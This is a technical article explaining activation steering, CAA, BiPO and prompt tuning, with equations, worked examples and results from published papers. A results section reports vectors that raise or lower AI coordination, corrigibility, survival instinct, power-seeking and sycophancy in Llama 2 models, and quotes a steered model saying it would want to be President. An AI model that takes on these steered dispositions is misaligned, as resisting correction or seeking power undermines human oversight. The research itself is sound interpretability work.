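# Steering language models by adding vectors to their activations, compared with prompt tuning and adapters

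## How a language model computes, and where it can be changed

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs. To shift the style or content of the output, an operator adds a fixed vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, to the intermediate results that the model computes for each token (a word or a piece of a word). This changes neither the text of the request nor the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Two older families of methods also leave the original weights unchanged. Prompt tuning trains a few vectors and places them at the input as though they were extra words. Adapters are small trained modules inside the model, and their close relative LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small trained change to the weight matrices.

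Researchers have seldom compared steering, prompt tuning and adapters. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note that studies of steering mostly compare one steering method with another, or with written prompts, and rarely with fine-tuning or adapters. They argue that steering is another way of adapting a model, one that changes its activations, whereas fine-tuning changes its weights and prompting changes its input.

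### From one token to the next

Most language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Today they are usually decoder-only transformers, which take a text and produce a probability for every possible next token. As an example, this section follows the last token, "open", through the model when a user types "what time does the library open".

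The model first looks up the token in a table that holds an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of $d = 4{,}096$ for the 8-billion-weight model in Meta's Llama 3 family. The embedding of "open" is the same in every sentence, so it holds nothing yet about libraries or questions.

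That context comes from the layers, of which there are $L$ (32 in this model). Write $h_i^{(0)}$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at the same position after layer $\ell$. Each such vector is an activation; other authors say "representation" or "hidden state" for the same thing. A layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, and it updates the activation twice:

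$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_1^{(\ell-1)}), \dots, \mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{(\ell-1)})\big)$$

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), a study of how steering relates to prompting, uses the same pair of equations without the normalisation.

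Each sublayer adds its output to the activation rather than replacing it, so after the last layer, $h_i^{(L)}$ is the embedding plus the outputs of all 64 sublayers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one sublayer adds remains in the sum for every later layer unless a later sublayer adds its negative. The paper studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and it found only hints that larger models cancel information in this way. But the additive structure follows from the equations, so it holds for models of any size. This structure makes steering possible, because a vector added from outside enters the sum in the same way as a sublayer's output.

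**Attention** is the only step that carries information from one token to another. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Write $x_j$ for the normalised activation at position $j$. Each head multiplies it by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query $q_i$ with the key of every position up to and including $i$, and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. (Without the division the scores grow with $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training would then stall.) A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the head's output is a weighted sum of values, multiplied by one more matrix:

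$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

If "open" could draw on only three tokens, "library", "time" and "the", with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the output would consist mostly of the value for "library". Since the weights sum to one, adding a token to the context reduces the weights of the others. The restriction to $j \le i$, called causal masking, prevents a token's activation from depending on later tokens.

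**The MLP** works on each position separately. It projects the activation to a larger width (14,336 in the Llama model), applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back to width $d$. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the output as a sum over the units in this wider layer, often called neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, stored in the weights. The MLP multiplies that vector by a number that depends on the input and adds the result to the residual stream. Like a neuron's output vector, a steering vector is a fixed direction, but its multiplier is the same for every input.

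**Normalisation** comes before each sublayer in modern models. The common form, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescales each entry by a learned factor; the older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Normalisation is needed because sublayers keep adding vectors to the residual stream. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) links the stream's growing length to the number of vectors accumulated by each layer. A vector of a given length therefore makes up a smaller share of the stream late in the model than early on.

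After layer $L$ the model normalises once more and multiplies by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score (a logit) per vocabulary entry. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_n^{(L)})\big)$$

where $n$ is the last position. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one. A chat model's first draw may settle a good deal about tone. "Hey" and "Certainly" lead to different answers, because every later token can attend to whichever one came up.

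### The cache of keys and values

The model can run that loop without putting the whole text through every layer again for each new token, because causal masking prevents earlier tokens from depending on later ones. The keys and values of earlier tokens therefore never change. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that computing the new token's activations uses nothing else from those tokens, so their queries can be discarded. The model stores the keys and values of every layer in a key-value cache, and from then on it computes activations for one new token at a time.

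The key-value cache takes more memory as the text gets longer, while the weights take the same amount regardless of length. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) identifies the cache as the largest use of memory when contexts are long. The Llama model has 32 attention heads of 128 dimensions each, but each group of four heads shares one set of keys and values, so only 8 sets are stored. For each token, the cache therefore holds 2,048 numbers per layer, or 65,536 across all layers. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about a gigabyte, and it would take four without the sharing.

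The cache also determines how long an intervention lasts. An extra vector at the input gets its own keys and values at each layer, and every later token can attend to them. Adding a vector to an existing token's activation after layer $\ell$ changes that token's entries above layer $\ell$ but not those up to it. The altered entries stay in the cache after the operator stops adding the vector, and, as Zhu and Zhu note, later tokens attend to them. A change to the weights makes the stored entries out of date, because they were computed with the old weights.

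Some recent models carry several parallel residual streams for each token, instead of one, and mix them between layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a transformer of this kind, and *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin et al., 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly adopt such designs. Each sublayer still takes in and returns one vector of width $d$, but the state after layer $\ell$ is a small stack of vectors, so anyone who wants to steer the model has to choose which of them to add to.

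### Weights, gradients and freezing

Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. Weights persist from one text to the next, and they come from training. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets out the procedure. The model runs over a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ from the training data, and at each position one checks what probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss adds up the negative logarithms:

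$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. A token that had probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the loss, and one that had probability 0.1 contributes 2.3. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

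$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

with $\eta$ the step size. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. To turn the result into a chat model they train it further, on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers. After that the weights stay fixed, and the model generates text without learning from it.

Full fine-tuning continues the same procedure on new data and updates every weight. Freezing a model means excluding $\theta$ from the updates. The developer instead adds a small set of new numbers $\phi$, such as vectors at the input or the entries of a small module, and applies the gradient step only to $\phi$. This avoids updating and storing a new copy of billions of weights. However, the gradient must still be computed back through every layer after $\phi$, frozen or not, because $\phi$ affects the loss only through those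 layers.

A steering vector can be one such $\phi$, trained by gradient descent. It can also be a difference-in-means vector, which is computed from the model's activations on a set of example texts and requires no loss or gradient.

### Three places to intervene

Suppose we want a chat model to answer formally. Asked for the library's opening time, it should reply "The library opens at nine o'clock" rather than "Doors open at 9!" The simplest method is text prompting, which means writing "Answer in a formal register" above the request and changing nothing else. A method that takes more effort is worth using only if it has some advantage over text prompting.

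Formality is a fair test for steering. It applies to answers on any subject, so a constant push in one direction might produce it, and it requires no knowledge that the model lacks. An instruction such as "be formal with customers and casual with colleagues" would be harder, because the right push would depend on the input. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests steering on 36 stylistic preferences, and *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) includes formality. In one sample from the second paper, steering at strength 1 yields a reply that begins "I would suggest that you approach the individuals in question". At strength 4, the reply begins "Upon having having having" and remains incoherent.

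The first place to intervene is at the input embeddings. In prompt tuning, a developer inserts, say, twenty vectors of width $d$ where the embeddings of an instruction would go, and trains them by gradient descent on requests paired with formal replies. These vectors, called a soft prompt, need not match the embeddings of any real words. The frozen model processes them like the embeddings of any other tokens.

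Steering changes the activations between layers. In the difference-in-means version, the developer runs the model on a set of formal replies and a set of informal ones, averages the activations at one layer over each set, and subtracts the informal average from the formal one. While the model answers, the operator adds a multiple of that difference to the activations at the same layer. A trained steering vector is added in the same place, but its values are learned by gradient descent on the formal replies. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) also edits activations between layers, but it computes each edit from the activation being changed instead of adding a fixed vector.

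The last place to change the model is in or beside its weights. A developer could insert a bottleneck adapter, a small network that reduces the activation to a few dimensions and expands it again, or use LoRA to add a low-rank change to some of the weight matrices. Both would train on the same formal replies and leave the original weights frozen. Ostermann and colleagues group both methods with prompt tuning because all three train only a small set of parameters and keep most of the model frozen. In what they add to the computation, however, adapters and LoRA are closer to ReFT. Their contributions depend on the activation they receive, so either could in principle learn to answer customers formally and colleagues casually.

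## Adding a vector to the activations at a chosen layer

Steering inserts one extra step into the model's computation. When layer $\ell$ has produced the activation of the token at position $i$, the operator replaces it:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, which has as many entries as the activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The layers up to $\ell$ run as usual, and later layers use the altered activation.

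To make the library's assistant formal, an operator first picks a layer, say the 13th of 32, and obtains a vector $v$ for formality at that layer. The operator then chooses whether to change all tokens, only those the model generates, or only the first few, and sets a strength $\alpha$. Operators usually try several values on sample requests and read the answers, since a small $\alpha$ leaves them casual and a very large one ruins the text. A negative $\alpha$ makes the answers more casual, as in "Doors open at 9!" During generation, code attached to layer 13 adds $\alpha v$ to the activations at the chosen positions. Detaching the code restores the original model. The operator needs access to the model's activations, so a company's text interface is generally not enough, as Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) note in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*.

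### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries and its vocabulary only two words, "good" and "bad". The final activation is $h = (1, 2)$. The unembedding matrix has the row $(1, 0)$ for "good" and $(0, 1)$ for "bad", so the logits are 1 and 2, and

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^2} \approx 0.27$$

Adding $v = (1, -1)$ with strength $\alpha = 1$ changes the activation to $(2, 1)$ and raises $P(\text{good})$ to 0.73. At $\alpha = 3$, the activation becomes $(4, -1)$ and the probability rises to 0.993. Each unit of strength multiplies the odds of "good" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The vector $(1, 1)$ has the same length but would leave the probability unchanged, because it raises both logits equally and the softmax depends only on their difference.

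A different input might give $h = (3, 0)$, for which the probability of "good" is already 0.95. Adding $v$ once raises it to 0.993, which the first input reached only at three times the strength. The same vector is added however much of the behaviour is already present, so $\alpha$ alone does not determine how the steered model behaves. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats this as a major limitation of adding a fixed vector.

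Real models also normalise the activation before reading it out. With RMSNorm (and no learned rescaling), the probabilities in the first example become 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85 at strengths of 0, 1 and 3, and they never exceed 0.88 at any strength. As $\alpha$ grows, the normalised activation approaches the direction of $v$, and the original $h$ matters less and less. Turner and colleagues came close to this extreme with one vector that, at its working strength, was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. They estimate that it made up around 90% of the stream after normalisation. The text stayed coherent, perhaps because their method overwrites only a few early positions.

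### The addition as a bias

The last step in a layer's MLP multiplies a vector $z$ of neuron outputs by a matrix $W$. In many models it then adds a learned vector $b$, called a bias, which is the same for every token. With steering, the layer's result is

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + W z_i + b + \alpha v = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + W z_i + (b + \alpha v)$$

Adding $\alpha v$ at every position is therefore the same as replacing the layer's bias $b$ with $b + \alpha v$. In a model without biases, such as Llama, it is the same as giving the layer a bias of $\alpha v$. An operator who wants the effect to be permanent can write $\alpha v$ into the model file and remove the extra code.

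Adding a steering vector is equivalent to adding a bias to the layer only under two conditions. First, the vector must be added at every position, because an ordinary bias cannot switch on and off from token to token. Turner and colleagues call their vectors "virtual bias terms", but this is imprecise because they add them only near the start of the text. Second, the bias must be the last operation in the layer. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) considers a bias inside the layer, followed by another function. The training gradient for that bias has to pass back through the function, whereas the gradient for a steering vector does not, so training on the same data would change the two differently.

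### How the change reaches later layers and later tokens

The vector itself stays in the residual stream to the end of the model, but the later sublayers also read it, and their outputs change. If $\Delta_i$ stands for the sum of those changes, the final activation is

$$h_i^{(L)} + \alpha v + \Delta_i$$

A vector added after the last layer has no $\Delta_i$ and acts directly on the logits. A vector added at an earlier layer can work mainly through $\Delta_i$, which varies with the input even though $v$ does not.

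Part of what attention contributes to $\Delta_i$ is constant, though. If the operator steers every position, and we ignore normalisation, every value vector in a head shifts by $\alpha W_V v$. Since the attention weights sum to one, this shifts the head's output by $\alpha W_O W_V v$ whatever those weights are. The keys also all shift by the same vector, which adds the same amount to every score for a given query and so cancels in the softmax. This cancellation is only approximate in models like Llama, which rotate keys according to their position. The shift in the queries does not cancel, and it can redirect attention from some tokens to others.

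Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, traced these routes in two models, Qwen2.5-Math (7 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They trained a single steering vector at one layer at a time to improve the models' answers to mathematics problems, then measured how the activations changed at later layers. In the Qwen model, the shift one layer later pointed in almost the same direction for every token, with a cosine similarity to the average shift of at least 0.8 (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). At layers after that, the shifts varied more in direction, though they never became perpendicular to their average. They were nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at the later layer itself, so steering at an early layer is not equivalent to adding the later layer's vector.

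In the last layer of the Qwen model, the trained vector mostly made the answer begin with the word "To". When Sinii and colleagues left the model unsteered and put "To" at the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier did more. When they inserted it after the last layer's attention step, so that it could affect only that layer's MLP and the readout, more than half of its gain remained. Feeding it to the values of one attention head recovered the rest, by the constant route through attention described above, while feeding it to the queries or keys of any head had little effect. In Llama, they could not trace the remaining gain to any single head.

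Steering a token also affects later tokens, through its cached keys and values and through the text generated so far, so a method can change the activations at a few tokens and still influence a whole answer.

### Vectors computed from contrasting examples

According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the methods that compute $v$ from contrasting examples differ mainly in how many examples they use, where they read the activations, and whether they transform the result.

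Turner and colleagues' method, Activation Addition, needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The operator pads the shorter prompt with spaces to match the longer one's token count, runs each through the model up to the chosen layer, and subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at each token position. This gives one vector per position. The operator multiplies these vectors by the strength and adds them to the activations of the user's prompt at that layer, starting at the first token. GPT-2-XL had continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vectors added it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

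Subtracting the second prompt removes much of what the two have in common, such as being a short text at the start of a document. In an example from Turner and colleagues, pairing "Love" with a blank prompt did not work. They also subtracted the embedding of "Calm" from that of "Anger" and added the result at layer 20, but the text became barely angrier. Using activations from layer 20 instead did make the text angry, so the layers in between must have produced most of the useful direction.

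In their main test of where to steer GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings at each layer in turn. They counted wedding-related words in the completions of "I went up to my friend and said". The vector worked even at the first layer. Its effect peaked at layer 6, where more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering, and weakened at later layers. Turner and colleagues write that middle layers are most effective, but layer 6 of 48 is early. The best layer also depended on the subject. It was layer 6 for love and layer 23 for a vector that produced conspiracy theories.

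Another test used 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings, to check whether the wedding vector raised the probability of real text on that subject. It measured perplexity, which falls as the model gives the actual words higher probability. Steering multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on sentences about weddings and by 0.994 on others. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead multiplied it by 0.890 and 1.132, so the inserted word helped almost as much on wedding sentences but made predictions worse on the others.

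Two further experiments used the love–hate vector on larger models. In the first, the vector lowered the average toxicity score on 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT (6.7 billion weights) and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3 8B. In the second, the models had to continue negative film reviews positively, and the vector raised the success rate from 44.5% to 56.4% for OPT and from 41.7% to 66.9% for Llama 3.

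Turner and colleagues claimed the best result to date on the second task, but they compared their method on Llama 3 with rival methods run on older models. On OPT, a rival method called PREADD-S succeeded 62.4% of the time, though its text was much less fluent. The fluency comparison is also uneven, because Turner and colleagues sampled their steered text only from the most probable next tokens, while the rivals' published figures came from unrestricted sampling, which tends to produce less fluent text.

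The showpiece examples fared less well on another model. Of five that Turner and colleagues list for Llama-13B, three failed to reproduce: the anger vector, one meant to suppress talk of people getting hurt, and one meant to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, likewise judged the method inconsistent across behaviours and sensitive to the prompt. (Later papers often cite this work under Panickssery's earlier surname, Rimsky.)

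**Contrastive Activation Addition**, or CAA, is their remedy. It averages over hundreds of pairs, which makes $v$ a difference-in-means vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h_{+,n}^{(\ell)} - h_{-,n}^{(\ell)}\Big)$$

Each pair consists of two texts with the same multiple-choice question but different answer letters at the end. For example, one question is whether the model consents to being changed so that it speaks less formally, with "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as the choices. The method subtracts one text's activations at the answer letter from the other's. The result includes the difference between consenting and refusing, but also the difference between the letters A and B. Averaging over the pairs removes the letter difference only if the answer that shows the behaviour is A about as often as B.

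Panickssery and colleagues built vectors for seven behaviours from between 290 and 1,000 pairs each. They added them at every token after the user's prompt in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, and tested each on 50 new questions. They tried every layer with strengths of 1 and −1 and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model and at layers 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger. For refusal, the activations of the two kinds of answer first separated visibly at layer 10. The layer-13 vector also worked when they added it at earlier layers, in some cases better than at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They think the model has already used the information by then. They caution that they held the strength constant across layers while activations grow larger with depth, which may have skewed the choice of layer.

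The table gives their results without any system prompt or fine-tuning. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. GPT-4 rated the answers to the open-ended questions from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour | 13B, multiple choice: α = −1 / 0 / +1 | 7B, open-ended: α = −1 / 0 / +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
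| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Most rows support Panickssery and colleagues' claim that CAA consistently steered all seven behaviours, and the change for corrigibility is large. But adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy on the multiple-choice questions, and adding the refusal vector did not change the open-ended ratings. In the survival row, a higher GPT-4 rating means less survival instinct, because GPT-4 was instructed to give high marks for accepting shutdown.

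### Why the average does well, and when it does not

Averaging is not the only way to turn contrasting examples into a direction. One alternative takes the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. Another trains a classifier to separate the two sets of activations and uses its weights as the vector. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared these approaches and offer a short argument for the average. Suppose the aim is for $v$ to carry each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner, measured by squared distance:

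$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h_+ - h_- - v\big\|^2$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $v = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$, the mean difference. A principal component of the differences can miss this direction altogether. For example, if every pair differed by the same vector, that vector would be the perfect one to add, but the differences would not vary and so would have no principal component. A classifier tends to find a similar direction, but in Im and Li's data its vector was much too short.

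Im and Li tested seven behaviours on a Llama chat model with 7 billion weights, choosing the strength separately for each method. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference worked best for all seven. For corrigibility, it brought the average probability of the matching answer to 86%, against 79% for the classifier and 64% for the principal component of the differences. Steering worked best with vectors from around layer 13, and the residual stream gave better results than three other points inside the layer. On open-ended questions, the mean difference was best for only four behaviours and the classifier for three, with a wide margin on corrigibility. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns distances between activations. A vector that is optimal in that sense need not have the largest effect on what the model writes.

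Im and Li also found that, on questions where the unsteered model already favoured the matching answer, the mean-difference vector lowered that answer's probability for every behaviour, by between 7 and 53 points. This happens because the objective fits $v$ to move negative examples and doesn't account for the effect on activations that are already positive.

Even when each positive example is paired with a negative one, a single vector can suit some pairs and not others. Suppose the two differences in one dataset are both $(1, -1)$, and those in another are $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, -3)$. Both datasets yield the mean $(1, -1)$, but each difference in the second has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 to that mean. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the average of this similarity directional agreement and finds that CAA steers more reliably where it is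 high. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern across several model families, in which vectors work better when the positive and negative activations are better separated. It also notes that later work has tempered early optimism about steering, because success varies with the concept, the prompt template, the dataset and the layer. An operator can measure both directional agreement and separation from the example texts before steering.

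### Vectors trained by gradient descent

A computed vector describes how the model's activations differ between two sets of texts, but the calculation doesn't use what the model writes after the vector is added. Developers can instead train a steering vector $v$ by choosing a loss on the model's output and adjusting $v$ to reduce it. They usually initialize $v$ to zero or small random numbers.

The plainest choice is the language-modelling loss. For requests $x$ paired with desired answers $y$, such as formal replies about the library, it is

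$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, v)$$

where $p(\cdot\,;v)$ is the steered model's probability. This is the same loss that trains the model itself, with $v$ in place of the weights. If $g_i$ is the gradient that arrives at position $i$ of the chosen layer, the gradient for $v$ is $\alpha\sum_i g_i$, summed over the steered positions. Every example thus contributes to one shared vector, and pushes that conflict between examples cancel out.

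Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used this loss for a narrower purpose. They trained a separate vector for each of 256 sentences to make the smallest GPT-2 model (12 layers, 117 million weights) produce that sentence, given only a start marker. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), a later account of the work, credits it with coining the term "steering vector" and defines the term as a vector that can make the model reproduce one sentence exactly. Today the term usually means a vector that works across many inputs.

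Subramani and colleagues scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and gives 100 for a perfect match. Vectors added in the middle of the model did best. At layer 6 they scored 100 when added at every token and 99.8 when added only at the first. Vectors added at the embeddings scored 34, and those added just before the readout scored 7. The low score before the readout makes sense because a vector added there shifts the logits the same way at every step, which favours the same words each time and cannot produce a sentence. The researchers suspected that the embeddings did poorly because they hold only low-level information.

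They then averaged the trained vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. CAA later did the same with activations. With a multiple of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting the same multiple turned "the taste is excellent!" into repetitive text about bitter taste, and only a multiple of 2 gave a clean negative sentence.

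A second kind of loss uses pairs of answers, one wanted and one unwanted. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, developed it after finding a weakness in CAA's use of answer letters. They gave Llama 2 a question about secretly keeping a buried treasure, appended the letter for keeping it, and added CAA's wealth-seeking vector. The model still recommended honesty, so the activation at the letter had evidently not captured an intention to keep the treasure. Panickssery and colleagues had reported that the model typically goes on to justify whichever letter it is given, so the mismatch may be confined to certain questions. Cao and colleagues saw it most often when the chosen option was unethical.

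Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), therefore trains on full written answers. Let $r_T$ be the answer that shows the target behaviour, $r_O$ the opposite answer and $q$ the question. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(d\beta \log\frac{p(r_T\mid q;\,dv)}{p(r_T\mid q)} - d\beta\log\frac{p(r_O\mid q;\,dv)}{p(r_O\mid q)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction compares an answer's probability with and without steering. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the steered model may move from the original. With $\beta = 1$ and $d = 1$, the loss is 0.69 before training, when both fractions are 1. It falls to 0.22 if the vector doubles the probability of $r_T$ and halves that of $r_O$. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions, so a vector that made both answers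 less likely could also lower it, if the probability of $r_O$ fell by a larger factor.

The factor $d$ is chosen at random to be $+1$ or $-1$ at each training step. When $d$ is $-1$, $-v$ is added to the activations and the loss favours the opposite answer. This trains the vector to work in both directions, which a difference-in-means vector is only assumed to do.

Cao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed a behaviour. Llama 2 7B averaged 1.67 for power-seeking without steering, 2.38 at a steering strength of 1 and 1.20 at −1. When asked whether it would want to be President of the United States, the unsteered model answered that it would not personally aspire to the role, but at a strength of 2 it answered "Yes, I would definitely want to". Across four such personas, their vectors produced a wider range of ratings than CAA's. They added both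 sets of vectors at layer 15, but Panickssery and colleagues had found the strongest effect around layer 13, so that layer may not have been the best one for CAA. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* has since proposed another preference loss, RePS.

The third option needs no model answers at all, only a way to score the answers that the steered model produces. This is how Sinii and colleagues trained their mathematics vectors. For each problem the model writes 16 solutions, and a program checks the final results. The reward of each solution minus the average reward for that problem is its advantage $a$, and training moves $v$ along

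$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,a \,\nabla_v \log p(y \mid x;\, v)\,\big]$$

which makes the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less so. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) applies the idea with one vector at the end of every layer. Such a vector need not stand for any property that a person would think to name, as the one that mostly made answers begin with "To" illustrates. With contrasting examples, by contrast, the operator has to name the property before there is anything to compute.

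## Prompt tuning: trained vectors at the input

A soft prompt adds extra positions to the input, and the model's attention carries their effect to the other tokens, whereas a steering vector changes activations the model has already computed. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the method in this form.

To train a soft prompt for formal replies, a developer first chooses a number of vectors, say $m = 20$, and gives them starting values. These can be random, or they can be the embeddings of real words, such as those in "Answer in a formal register". For each training request, the model looks up the embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as usual, and the developer's code puts the new vectors in front:

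$$[\,p_1, \dots, p_m,\; x_1, \dots, x_n\,]$$

The frozen model runs over this sequence followed by the desired reply. The loss is the same language-modelling loss that can train a steering vector, with these $m$ vectors in place of $v$. The gradient passes back through every layer to the input, but each step updates only the $m$ vectors. The loss counts only the reply's tokens, and in a decoder-only model a soft prompt can affect those tokens only through its keys and values, so the whole training signal reaches it through attention.

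After training, the same vectors precede every request. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, twenty of them come to 81,920 numbers.

### How the gap to full fine-tuning closed

Lester and colleagues tested the method on T5, a family of Google models in which one transformer reads the input and another writes the output. Their benchmark was SuperGLUE, a set of eight English tasks such as answering yes/no questions about a passage. They trained a separate soft prompt of 100 vectors for each task.

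Prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning in the smaller models, but the gap shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. At that size, prompt tuning matched even full fine-tuning on all eight tasks together, with over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters. Most of the smaller models needed more than one vector to do well, and they did better when the vectors started as embeddings of the possible answers. The largest model gave strong results with a single vector, and random starting values worked as well as any others.

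Soft prompts also did far better than written ones. T5-Large with a soft prompt beat GPT-3 with a text prompt containing a few examples, even though GPT-3 is over 220 times its size. But the soft prompts were trained on the full labelled dataset, while GPT-3 was given only the examples that fitted in its input.

Before freezing the T5 models used in these results, Lester and colleagues trained each one for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text, a tenth as many steps as its original training. T5 had originally learned to fill gaps in damaged text, and every output in that training began with a special marker. The researchers added the extra training because they suspected that a soft prompt could not easily override this behavior. Without it, several mid-sized models scored 0% on many tasks because they copied parts of the input or wrote nothing, though the largest model still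 gave strong results.

Training only a few vectors seemed to help on unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, the soft prompt scored 66.8 on questions from school textbooks, compared with 54.3 for the fully fine-tuned model. These scores measure overlap with the correct answer. The difference was the largest among six such tests, and full fine-tuning scored higher on two of them, by 1.2 and 1.8 points. Lester and colleagues think a frozen model is less able to memorise quirks of its training data.

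The trained vectors are hard to interpret. Their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary form sensible clusters, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequence as a whole doesn't form an instruction. The prompts for one set of yes/no questions often lay near the words "science" and "technology", and about a fifth of those questions were about nature or science.

Researchers still train vectors at the input. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train one vector for each behaviour and place it after the request.

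### Prefix tuning: keys and values at every layer

In prompt tuning, the developer controls only what enters the first layer. The frozen model computes the soft prompt's keys and values in all the layers above. A few months earlier, *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) had proposed training those keys and values directly in every layer. In the Llama model, each position of such a prefix takes 65,536 numbers, sixteen times as many as one soft-prompt vector.

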